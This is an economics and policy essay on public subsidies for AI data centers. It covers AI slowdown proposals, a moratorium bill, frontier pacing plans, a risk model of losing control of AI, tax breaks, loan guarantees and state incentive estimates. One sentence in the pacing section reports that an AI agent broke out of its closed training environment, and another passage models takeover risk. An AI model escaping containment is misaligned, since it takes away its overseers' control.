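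The essay lists a general decline in funding as one way AI could slow down. Another is reducing the computing power available for AI, for example by regulating production and trade. The essay suggests that people stop putting their careers or millions of dollars into AI progress, and that they try to persuade researchers, funders and chip makers to do the same. A legislature that pays part of the cost of a data center is a funder, so this advice would apply to it.

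Grace also answers the claim that restraint is futile by pointing out that societies have held back many valuable technologies out of caution, including human cloning and nuclear power. In the United States, regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The vaccine example also shows how much harm restraint can do.

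Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk too often treat a limited delay as no delay at all. This matters for subsidies because withholding them would not stop AI development. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend would continue, perhaps a little more slowly, so the question is how much a short delay is worth.

### The moratorium bill

In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a much stronger measure, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed new laws. The ban would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site of more than 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips.

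To end the ban, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before their release and make sure workers share in the economic gains. New data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment. They would have to get the consent of nearby communities, create union jobs, and receive no government subsidy. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on AI data centers and certify in them that each one had used no federal, state or local subsidies.

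The sponsors argue that the bill would slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026), but this is their reason for the moratorium, not the ban on subsidies. The ban appears among the protections for communities and workers, and it would apply only to data centers built after Congress had passed the safety laws. By then, on the sponsors' own account, the main reason for slowing AI down would be gone.

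Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March, the Associated Press had judged the legislation unlikely to advance in either chamber, in PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

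Declining to subsidize data centers is a far smaller step than a moratorium. A moratorium forbids projects that companies would pay for themselves, so it needs inspectors, a legal definition of an AI data center, and a rule for ending it. The Senate bill also needs a ban on chip exports to countries without similar laws, because companies could otherwise build there. A government that declines to subsidize saves money and leaves companies free to build, but if it acts alone, the project may just move to a neighbor. Someone who finds the moratorium too drastic could therefore still oppose the subsidies.

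Grace's essay comes closer than the bill to arguing that support should be withheld because it would speed up AI progress, but it addresses funders in general, not tax breaks for data centers.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sawyer signed anyway, preferring a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

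The companies' main difficulty is that none can slow down alone without losing ground to the others, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because an agent broke out of its closed training environment. OpenAI said the pause had hurt it competitively.

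OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It proposed basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. However, as Constantin points out, OpenAI did not suggest where to set that limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own scores and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants above all to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. But perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for good results. A limit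 on perplexity alone would therefore leave companies free to improve their models through reinforcement learning. Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool but writes that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system of pacing would have to offset.

These proposals limit the models, whereas a subsidy affects the number of chips, which is an imperfect guide to progress. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

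A company can also support pacing and still want public money. In 2025, a year before it proposed limits on AI, OpenAI urged the White House to work with Congress on extending the chip factory tax credit to data centers. The two requests are compatible if the limits hold. Once every developer had stopped at an agreed limit, extra chips could serve customers or safety researchers without producing a more dangerous model. But companies with more chips would reach the limit sooner, and the owners of expensive data centers might push to raise it. While there is no agreed limit, a subsidy can also speed up the most advanced models.

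### How much a delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates what extra time could achieve. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI developer that divides its chips among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. The chance that this happens in a given month, if it has not happened yet, is called the hazard:

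hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of each advance × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

The danger of running a model adds up with every month of use. The danger of advancing capabilities depends on how far they rise, so a slower developer that reaches the same level runs the same total risk from advancing. Each increase of about 0.69 in S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves both dangers.

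Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group expects that AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work. It puts the probability of catastrophe at that speed at 75 percent. Both figures are judgments, and many experts think catastrophe is much less likely. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

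In this scenario, a month of safety research at the usual rate removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. An extra month at the start, before the developer moves on to stronger models, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent. If the probability started at 10 percent and safety research worked equally well, the extra month would lower it to about 9.2 percent. A subsidy that took away one day of that time would then add roughly 0.1 percentage points of risk in the first case and 0.03 in the second, which are small increases in the probability of an enormous loss.

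The value of a delay falls over time because the developer is running more dangerous models while it waits. From about month 16, an extra month at the usual rate of safety research does more harm than good. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can only add to the time people spend exposed to dangerous models. In that case, one rule in the paper, which limits capability research to 7.7 percent of the developer's chips, down from 50 percent, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The claim that less time means less safety therefore depends on whether safety research works, and nobody has measured how much it reduces the danger.

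Gan's main question is whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly danger and delay. The hazard may not exceed about 0.05 a month, and no stage of development may come more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the developer. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so the developer would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take 17.2 of the developer's 30 months even if every chip went to safety research. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

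One plan is to spend a year on safety research alone and then follow the original development path a year late. This can work only if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the plan cuts the probability of catastrophe to 8 percent. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, and they would receive nothing for the first 30 months.

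Gan does not model subsidies, since the developer's computing power doubles every six months whatever the regulator does. But the equations suggest that extra chips can help or hurt. A developer with no limits would use them to move through the stages of development faster, leaving less time for safety research between stages. Growing computing power helps in the plan that starts with a year of safety research. After that year, the developer has four times as many chips, so it can carry out its planned capability research with one-eighth of them instead of half and use the rest for safety. A subsidy might therefore reduce the danger if the government reserved the chips for safety research, though Gan notes that inspectors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research.

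### Whether faster progress is safer

*Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner and economist Philip Trammell, argues that concern for human survival should usually lead people to speed technology up. If some stages of development are dangerous, people are safer when they get through them quickly. Societies also spend more on safety as they become richer, and some new technologies, such as vaccines, reduce risks directly. The newsletter Faster, Please! supports the paper's conclusion in its article *AI acceleration*.

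A simple example shows when faster development lowers the total risk. Suppose AI development takes ten steps. A hurried developer finishes them in 5 years with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe at each step, while a careful one takes 20 years with a 1 percent risk at each. Each year of waiting also carries a risk, from existing AI systems or from a war or pandemic that better technology might have prevented.

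| Risk in each year of waiting | Total risk over 5 hurried years | Total risk over 20 careful years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 19 percent | 11 percent |
| 1 percent | 22 percent | 26 percent |

The careful developer does better when waiting is fairly safe, but speed matters more than care when each year carries a substantial risk. In Gan's scenario, running the first model carries a risk of only about 0.24 percent a month, so an early delay adds little risk compared with the later danger it prevents.

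Aschenbrenner and Trammell write about technology in general over the long run, and they also want people to manage the risks as technology advances. A subsidy for AI chips speeds up one technology, perhaps by weeks. That is too little time for a country to grow much richer and spend the money on safety, but regulators may have less time to prepare. Their argument supports the subsidy if the risks of waiting are high and better AI would reduce them, but less so if most of the danger comes from the new AI systems themselves.

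The economist Chad Jones is more cautious. He finds that if people are very risk-averse, even infinite wealth might not justify a chance of extinction. They might accept more danger if AI helped them live longer, because the added years would offset the risk of dying. This again makes medical progress one of the strongest reasons to develop AI quickly.

### Whether delay stores up a sudden jump

Another objection is that a delay now could make progress more abrupt later. If developers stop training better models but chips and research ideas keep accumulating, AI could advance very quickly once training resumes. People who study AI call this an "overhang". The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement that left computing power unused could lead to such a jump when the agreement ended.

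A faster restart is not always more dangerous in Gan's model. A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime. The developer waits while running the initial model, which is fairly safe, and then has more chips, so it spends less time running each of the more dangerous models that follow. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability of catastrophe. These results assume that advancing twice as fast only doubles the monthly danger of advancing. If the danger more than doubles, for example because developers skip tests, the fast restart could cancel the benefit of the pause.

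The objection applies more to a pause than to withholding a subsidy. During a pause, developers may keep buying chips, which they can use for training as soon as it ends. Without a subsidy, companies install fewer chips, so they have fewer to move to training. Better research methods could still accumulate, and a later building boom would let developers apply those methods all at once, but they would first have to obtain the chips and connect them to power. The Senate's moratorium carries more risk of a jump, because companies could save money and prepare construction plans while waiting for the ban to end.

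Grace lists a related point about safety research among the objections to slowing AI down. If researchers learn most from models that are almost dangerous, an early delay wastes time that would be more useful later. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause for safety research. Starting the pause immediately is best in the basic scenario. Waiting until about month 9 is slightly better if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. In that case, the later pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate one.

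## The case against funding: cost, fairness and financial risk

Many opponents would object to subsidies even if public money had no effect on how fast AI improves. Free-market economists don't want officials choosing which industries to support. Campaigners against corporate power think public services need the money more than the richest companies do. Financial critics worry that taxpayers will cover the losses if the AI boom ends badly.

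Complaints about waste and fairness are strongest if companies would build the same data centers without help, since the public then gets little or nothing for its money. But in that case subsidies would not bring dangerous AI any sooner. Opponents can therefore agree that a subsidy should end while disagreeing about whether it speeds up AI.

### Governments choosing industries

*Industrial Policies* (Miron, 2026) gives the Cato Institute's general argument that officials lack the information markets generate and that political pressure distorts their choices. If a legislature overestimates demand for AI, it loses taxpayers' money and the companies it subsidizes have a strong incentive to ask for more, whereas a company that makes the same mistake with its own money has to stop building.

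Miron's examples include the 2018 steel tariffs and Solyndra, a solar panel maker that failed after the Obama administration backed it. The tariffs protected steelmakers but reduced employment overall because other industries had to pay more for steel. Supporters of industrial policy often cite South Korea's growth. Miron replies that Brazil and India protected their industries for decades with poor results, and that the industries South Korea subsidized were not the ones most closely linked to its growth.

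Most of these governments were trying to build up or protect industries that struggled to attract private money or compete. Data centers have no such trouble, so subsidies for them are less likely to support a failure but more likely to pay for something that would happen anyway. Lincicome compares them to subsidies for sports stadiums, where owners get cities to bid against each other. If Virginia and North Carolina each offer $100 million, the company may collect the money for building where it already wanted to.

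Lincicome would pair repeal of the subsidies with faster permits and private power supplies, a combination that could speed up construction. He does not want fewer data centers, and he thinks the subsidies give supporters of a moratorium perhaps their only legitimate grievance.

### Public money for the richest companies

Good Jobs First objects that tax breaks let some of the world's richest companies avoid paying into the communities where they build, as Pluribus News' *States spend billions on data center incentives* reports. In one of the group's largest examples, it estimates that an Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, will receive $8.2 billion, according to Fortune (2026). About half comes from a 50-year tax abatement and the rest from a separate 35-year tax break, both of which will outlast many generations of servers. Together they average nearly $200 million a year while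 both are running.

The AI Now Institute argues that such deals take money from public schools, which get more of their funding from property taxes than from any other source. The argument applies most directly to property tax abatements. A sales tax exemption mainly reduces the state's general budget, so its effect on schools depends on what the state cuts or which other taxes it raises.

The fairness objection also applies to federal taxes. According to the tax research group ITEP, Microsoft reported $2.46 billion of current federal income tax in a recent year, compared with about $21 billion at the 21 percent rate. Faster write-offs for equipment accounted for two-thirds of the difference, but Microsoft does not disclose how much of this came from AI. Much of the tax is only postponed, although a company that buys more equipment every year can keep postponing it. ITEP's *Meta’s Outlandish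 Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* puts Meta's federal income tax at 3.5 percent of its 2025 profits and criticizes the company for claiming a research tax credit on data center equipment.

A county loses no revenue by granting a tax break to a data center that would not have come without it. Critics can still object that a small business pays sales tax on its computers while Amazon does not. Senator Ron Wyden argues in a white paper (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) that demand for data centers is so high that the existing incentives are "unnecessary and wasteful." Many state legislatures considered cutting the tax breaks in 2026, but only eight passed a bill to do so, and only Maine repealed them all, according to CBPP, a think tank that focuses on policies for people with low incomes.

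### Insuring private bets

Financial critics of loan guarantees worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else will bear the loss.

Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and safe government bonds pay 4 percent a year. There is a 90 percent chance that demand for AI holds up and the project brings in $11.2 billion after a year. If demand collapses, it brings in $2 billion. The average is $10.28 billion, a return of 2.8 percent, which is less than the bonds pay.

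The owner promises to repay lenders $9.36 billion at the end of the year. With a government guarantee, lenders are certain to get that money, so they lend $9 billion and earn the safe 4 percent. Without one, they might recover only $2 billion, so they lend $8.3 billion against the same promise, which works out to 13 percent interest.

| | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | $8.3 billion | $9.0 billion |
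| Interest rate | 13 percent | 4 percent |
| Owner's own money | $1.7 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Owner's profit if demand holds up | $0.13 billion | $0.84 billion |
| Owner's loss if demand collapses | $1.7 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Owner's average result | Loss of $0.05 billion | Profit of $0.66 billion |
| Taxpayers' loss if demand collapses | None | $7.4 billion |
| Taxpayers' average loss | None | $0.74 billion |

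The guarantee makes a poor investment profitable for the owner. Nine times out of ten, taxpayers lose nothing and the program looks like a success.

The owner also has a reason to gamble. Suppose a more speculative data center costs the same but has a 60 percent chance of bringing in $14 billion and a 40 percent chance of bringing in $2 billion. It loses $800 million on average. With the guaranteed loan, the owner makes an average profit of $1.8 billion because taxpayers lose an average of $2.9 billion. Without a guarantee, lenders would offer only $6.2 billion for this project. The guarantee removes their reason to check what the owner is building. A government can reduce the problem by guaranteeing only part of the loan, so that lenders also lose money if the project fails.

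According to Common Dreams, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in 2025 that a guarantee could "drop the cost of the financing" and let the company take on more debt, though she soon backed away from the idea. Senator Elizabeth Warren responded in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. She accepts that tax credits and loan guarantees are proper tools for supporting critical industries, but objects to using them when taxpayers carry the risk and investors take the gains. She also notes that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025.

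Warren also suspects that OpenAI may be tying itself so closely to the economy that the government would have to rescue it, according to a statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2025). If lenders expected such a rescue, they would charge less interest even without a written guarantee. Warren infers this strategy from OpenAI's debts and requests for help, but a company that only wanted cheaper financing would also take on debt and ask for help.

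A government would be more tempted to mount a rescue if the losses spread widely. *Who Pays for AI's Buildout?* (LeFlore, 2026), written for the financial reform group Better Markets, describes how technology companies increasingly keep data center debt off their books. Meta's Louisiana site relies on $27 billion of debt arranged this way. If such a project failed, some of the losses would fall on lenders, and a government might feel pressure to protect them.

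The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* claims that a bailout has already begun. Its examples include tax breaks, help with export sales, and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft. But the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and Microsoft was not about to collapse. "Subsidy" would be a more accurate word for most of the examples.

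### The tax advantage of borrowing

Federal tax law rewards borrowing even when the government doesn't guarantee the loan. In November 2026, Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argued that the law subsidizes debt for AI data centers, which encourages companies to borrow and adds to financial risk. A company can deduct interest it pays lenders but not dividends it pays shareholders, and it can also write off equipment immediately.

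Gale, Looney and Patel (2026), in *Corporate tax reform in the wake of the 2025 tax law*, object to combining these two deductions. Suppose a company borrows at 6 percent to buy $1 billion of servers, which bring in $1.05 billion over one year and are then worthless. The company has enough other profits to use the deductions.

| Millions of dollars | No taxes | Write-off only | Write-off and interest deduction |
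|---|---|---|---|
| Tax saved at purchase | 0 | 210 | 210 |
| Amount borrowed | 1,000 | 790 | 790 |
| Revenue after a year | 1,050 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Tax on the revenue | 0 | 220.5 | 220.5 |
| Loan repaid with interest | 1,060 | 837.4 | 837.4 |
| Tax saved on the interest | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Profit or loss | −10.0 | −7.9 | +2.1 |

If a company gets only the write-off, the government in effect pays 21 percent of the cost and takes 21 percent of the revenue, so an unprofitable investment stays unprofitable. If the company can also deduct interest, the investment becomes profitable. Batchelder (2026) writes in *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense* that tax experts in both parties have long agreed that the two tax breaks should never be combined.

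Thomas Brosy and Elena Patel estimate that investment in computer equipment faces an effective tax rate of minus 46 percent (cited in Pomerleau 2026, *What a Negative 46 Percent Tax Rate Means (And Does Not Mean)*). An effective tax rate compares an investment's return before and after tax. At minus 46 percent, a project that earns 5 percent before tax earns 7.3 percent after tax, so the subsidy is much smaller than 46 percent of the equipment's price. If the company in the example repaid its $790 million loan in equal steps over five years, deducting the interest would save it about $30 million, or 3 percent of what the servers cost. The government recovers some of this when lenders pay tax on the interest, but pension funds and many foreign lenders owe little or no tax on it.

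Companies can deduct interest only up to 30 percent of their adjusted income. The 2025 tax law loosened this cap by letting them calculate that income before subtracting write-offs, according to BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*. A company with $10 billion of income before write-offs and $8 billion of write-offs can now deduct up to $3 billion of interest instead of $600 million.

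The interest deduction and the immediate write-off are together worth most to companies that borrow heavily to buy equipment. Gale and colleagues would end the interest deduction and extend the immediate write-off to all investment. Batchelder would end the write-off for large companies. Either proposal would raise the cost of debt-financed data centers without singling out AI.

### The railroad precedent

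Critics who want conditions on public money often point to the railroads. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) starts with the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, which helped private companies build the first line across the American West. The government gave them alternating one-mile sections of land along the track. The land rose in value once trains arrived, so the companies profited from the project the public was subsidizing.

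The government also lent the companies money for 30 years at low interest. The companies then sold private bonds secured by the same assets. An 1864 amendment put those bondholders ahead of the government in line for repayment, so the public carried much of the risk even though the owners kept the profits.

Congress did set one condition, cheap transport for government freight and passengers, but this did not protect farmers in towns with a single line. They could pay up to twice as much per ton to ship to Chicago or Minneapolis as other customers paid for a longer trip on a route with competing railroads. After years of public anger, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, 25 years after the original act, and banned "undue or unreasonable preference or advantage" among customers.

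The land grants brought economic development, but also fraud, corruption and too much track. Miron blames these problems on the decision to subsidize, while Brookings blames the lack of conditions.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a farmer could not switch to another railroad, while a startup can rent chips from several cloud companies, often in another state. Those companies may still favor their own AI products when chips are scarce. Brookings also treats computing capacity like data, as something people can share without using it up. But a chip busy with one customer's work is unavailable to others, so equal access to a full data center would require rules about who has to wait.

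### Conditions on public money

Brookings proposes requiring companies that receive public money to offer computing power to everyone on fair and equal terms. It also wants people to be able to move their data between services, and it wants platforms to give rival AI models the same access to customers as their own. These rules would affect who uses the chips more than how many there are. They might spread AI research across more companies without slowing it.

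The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes much stricter conditions. Companies would have to cover the full cost of their electricity service, use only renewable energy, and follow all state and local approval rules. They could not accept state or local tax breaks or buy back their own shares, and no executive could earn more than $5 million until Congress passed strong protections against harm from data centers. A company that broke the terms would automatically have to return the money. Inspectors would check its claims against wage records and audited utility bills.

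The ban on share buybacks responds to a weakness in the CHIPS Act. The act bars companies from spending its grants on buybacks, but this achieves little because a grant can free up other money for the same purpose. The defense company BAE Systems received $35 million after buying back roughly $3 billion of its shares in 2021 and 2022.

Many large companies would probably refuse the AI Now Institute's terms, if only because of the pay limit. The institute might welcome that, since it wants to repeal the subsidies and says its conditions should not justify new ones. For cities that insist on offering property tax breaks, its *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* suggests a limit of 50 percent for about three years, after an independent study of costs and benefits.

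Andrew Leahey, a tax law professor, takes a middle position in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025). He does not object to industrial policy itself, but would require companies to share revenue with local communities, help pay for the grid, return money if promised jobs do not appear, and disclose every overlapping federal, state and local deal. Only 11 states disclose which companies receive data center tax breaks, Fortune reports, so a federal official may not know how much help a project already gets.

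### What supporters reply

Supporters point out that data centers pay other taxes. Lincicome, who opposes the subsidies, cites an estimate from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that data centers brought Northern Virginia more than $2 billion of tax revenue in 2024. Without the data centers, Loudoun County would have had to nearly double its residential property tax rate, costing a typical homeowner about $5,800 a year. But the industry is unusually concentrated there, so few other places could expect as much.

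Virginia's legislative auditors scored 75 incentive programs on economic benefits and on revenue returned to the state. The sales tax exemption was one of 19 to get the top score on both, according to an opinion column in Cardinal News. Each $1 million of forgone tax produced 84 jobs and $6.1 million of personal income. Grants produced more, at 137 jobs and $15.1 million, but all other types of incentive produced much less.

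The personal income goes to residents, not to the state budget. The auditors found that Virginia got back 48 cents of other tax revenue for each dollar it gave up, a loss of 52 cents. Critics call this kind of result a failure. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* notes that the few states to calculate their returns lose between 52 and 70 cents per dollar. The auditors' results also depend on how many data centers the exemption brought to Virginia, and they exclude any loss to another state if a project moved.

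The argument for sharing financial risk is that the whole country may benefit from having data centers at home. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. In the loan example, the first data center earns about $120 million less on average than government bonds would. If its security benefits are worth more than that, the country gains from building it. But the guarantee costs taxpayers an average of $740 million, most of which goes to the owner. The government could take back about $600 million on average, through a fee or a share of the profits, and still leave the owner with a reason to build.

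## Does the money add computing capacity?

The larger the share of a subsidy that goes to data centers companies would have built anyway, the less it can speed up AI. Economists call the share of subsidized investment that would not have happened otherwise its additionality. Money that goes to the remaining investment is a windfall for the companies. Suppose a state gives up $40 in tax for every $1,000 that companies invest in data centers, about what Virginia does. If 90 percent of the investment depends on the tax break, each extra dollar of investment costs the state about 4 cents. At 30 percent it costs 13 cents, and at 3 percent it costs $1.33, more than the investment itself. Official estimates of additionality for data centers range from 30 to 100 percent, but they all measure what a single state gains.

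### Georgia's two estimates

Justice and Shepherd attributed 30 percent of Georgia's data centers to the state's sales tax exemption and concluded that the other 70 percent would exist without it. About $332 million of the $474 million in state revenue that Georgia gave up in fiscal 2025 therefore went to data centers that would exist anyway. Georgia did not really lose the remaining $142 million, because without the exemption the other data centers would have gone elsewhere and paid the state no sales tax.

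Estimates of the jobs created by the exemption depend heavily on this share. The state auditor first counted every data center in the state as a result of the exemption, and so credited it with 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 jobs running data centers, as GPB reported. In January 2026, the auditor corrected those figures to 8,505 and 1,641, which are 30 percent of the originals.

Three years earlier, the same University of Georgia institute had attributed 90 percent of the state's data center activity to tax incentives, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *Weighing the costs and benefits of data centers in Georgia*. The Washington Examiner's *30% of Georgia’s data centers traced to 2018 tax break* also notes the contrast. The auditor's summary of the newer study doesn't explain how the researchers reached 30 percent, so it's unclear whether companies now care less about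 the tax or the researchers changed their method. Companies may well care less, since the AI boom has left them competing for sites.

Georgia had 63 active data centers at the time of the study, with 35 under construction and another 249 announced, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*. Because there is too little power for all of these projects, one that leaves because it lost a tax break may make room for another.

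### How Virginia arrived at 90 percent

Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), estimated in *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) that the state's exemption was responsible for up to 90 percent of the activity at the data centers using it. JLARC compared what the exemption had saved companies between fiscal 2010 and 2017, about $400 million, with the data centers' estimated operating costs over 20 years. The savings came to 21 percent of those costs. JLARC then converted that percentage into a share of activity using a scale developed by Timothy Bartik, an economist who studies business incentives.

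This method has two weaknesses. It leaves out everything else that attracts data centers, as JLARC acknowledges, and Northern Virginia has an exceptional fiber network, fairly cheap power, and big government customers. It also measures the exemption against operating costs. If $400 million is 21 percent of those costs, they total only about $1.9 billion over 20 years, whereas companies had already invested nearly $12 billion in Virginia data centers by 2017. By JLARC's own figures, the exemption is worth $33 per $1,000 of capital investment, or 3.3 percent. A company choosing a site has to pay for servers as well as electricity and staff, so 90 percent is probably too high.

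According to Time, a 2018 paper by Bartik on incentives in general found a much lower share, with incentives deciding between 2 and 25 percent of companies' location choices. Data centers could be more sensitive to these incentives than most businesses because they buy so much taxable equipment, but that would not justify ignoring the cost of the equipment itself.

JLARC also interviewed data center companies, which ranked incentives among their top four reasons for choosing a site. All of them said the exemption was the deciding factor between sites with similar costs. These companies benefit from the exemption, so they have good reason to stress its importance. Investment rose each time Virginia made the exemption more generous, but cloud computing was also growing quickly at the time. More than a quarter of the investment appears to have come from data centers that did not use the exemption.

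Five years later, JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) called it impossible to determine precisely how much the exemption matters. About 90 percent of the industry uses it, but a company can use a tax break without needing it. The audit's best new evidence is a comparison of the largest American markets. All are in states with an exemption or no sales tax, except California and northern New Jersey. Those two markets are small for places so close to Silicon Valley and New York's banks. This suggests that the tax affects where companies build, though land and electricity are also expensive in both places.

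The Virginia Department of Taxation still assumes, in its official estimate of whether the exemption pays for itself, that 90 percent of the investment would not have come without it. The department mentions that a more recent JLARC analysis put the share as high as 100 percent. It expects the investments of fiscal 2024 and 2025 to bring in $5.3 billion in state and local tax by 2029, compared with $3.2 billion in exemptions, for a net gain of $2.1 billion. It estimates that without the exemption, the other 10 percent of the investment would have produced $0.9 billion in tax.

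The result would reverse if the exemption were responsible for only 30 percent of the investment, which is Georgia's figure. Virginia would then have kept the other 70 percent without the exemption and collected $6.0 billion, which is $3.9 billion more than it collected with the exemption. Under the department's other assumptions, the exemption pays for itself only if it is responsible for at least 75 percent of the investment.

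### From one state to the whole country

A data center that only moves between states adds no chips to the country's total, so the share of a state's data centers that depend on its exemption has to be multiplied by the proportion of those that no other state would have attracted. If 30 percent of Georgia's data centers depend on the exemption, but nine out of ten of those would otherwise have gone to another state, then only 3 percent of Georgia's data centers add to the country's total. With the same nine-in-ten assumption, even Virginia's 90 percent would shrink to 9 percent.

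Nobody has measured the proportion, but people in the industry mostly describe the exemption as a way to win projects from other states. Jason El Koubi, who heads Virginia's economic development agency, warned in a response to the 2024 audit that ending the exemption would shift development to "competing markets," but he did not predict that companies would build less overall.

This also helps explain a remark in Georgia's earlier study that incentives may not "seal the deal" but that a lack of them can "kill the deal." When most states offer the same tax break, none gains much of an advantage from it, but companies may rule out a state that doesn't offer one.

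Repealing every state's exemption at once would have a different effect from repealing one state's, because a company could no longer avoid the tax by moving to another state. It would have to pay the tax, build abroad, or build less. The result can't be predicted from evaluations of a single state, because it depends on how much less equipment companies buy when it costs about 6 percent more.

### What the tax breaks are worth to a data center

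Phillips-Robins and colleagues provide the best available estimate of how tax breaks compare with other costs. They built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. In the model, the owner rents out Nvidia's GB200 chips at an initial price of $10 an hour and keeps them busy 70 percent of the time, which brings in nearly $200 million a month at first. Prices then fall as better chips come out, and the owner replaces the chips every four years.

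The model subtracts the cost of equipment, construction, power, staff and taxes over 12 years. It then adds a final value for the business of eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. It discounts future money at about 6 percent a year after inflation. The result for a typical American data center is about $10 billion.

| Change | Loss of value | Share of the total |
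|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million | 5.5 percent |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 4.4 percent |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million | 3.4 percent |
| Three-month delay | $178 million | 1.8 percent |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million | 1.7 percent |
| No immediate write-off | $61 million | 0.6 percent |

The $10 billion is what remains after the owner pays for the chips and everything else. Without either tax break, the project would still be worth about $9.6 billion, so the owner would build it anyway. The tax breaks would change the decision only for a project worth less than about $400 million. Revenue matters far more than the tax breaks. A 5 percent increase in revenue raises the data center's value by about 8.5 percent, so losing both tax breaks would lower that value about as much as losing a little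 over 2 percent of revenue.

If data centers are really this profitable, companies would normally keep building them until competition brought the profits down, so something other than taxes must be holding them back, such as a shortage of chips, power or sites. But the profits depend on an uncertain rental price. Large customers often pay less than the advertised rate, and the model assumes that each new generation of chips will earn about as much as the last. If revenue were 60 percent lower, the $10 billion would disappear, and a few hundred million dollars in tax breaks could determine whether a company builds.

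Most of the cost of a delay comes from discounting. At 6 percent a year, $10 billion received a year late is worth about $570 million less today. The model leaves out what an AI developer might lose if a rival released a better system during that year, so a delay may cost some companies much more. The model also discounts by whole years, which distorts the cost of shorter delays.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the write-off is worth much less than the earlier figure of about 3 percent of the servers' price. They use a lower discount rate and the actual depreciation rules, which already let American companies deduct much of the cost early.

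By these figures, competition between states could also sometimes delay computing capacity. If state incentives are worth $338 million and a year's delay costs $550 million, a company should be willing to wait six or seven months longer for a site that comes with the incentives. A state with generous tax breaks and slow permits could then attract a data center that would have opened sooner somewhere else. Incentives can also bring capacity online sooner when the generous state is a fast one, like Texas.

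Some projects could also leave the country. In the model, the United Arab Emirates already has a 3.5 percent advantage over the United States, not counting the recent war in the region. Ending all state incentives would roughly double that advantage.

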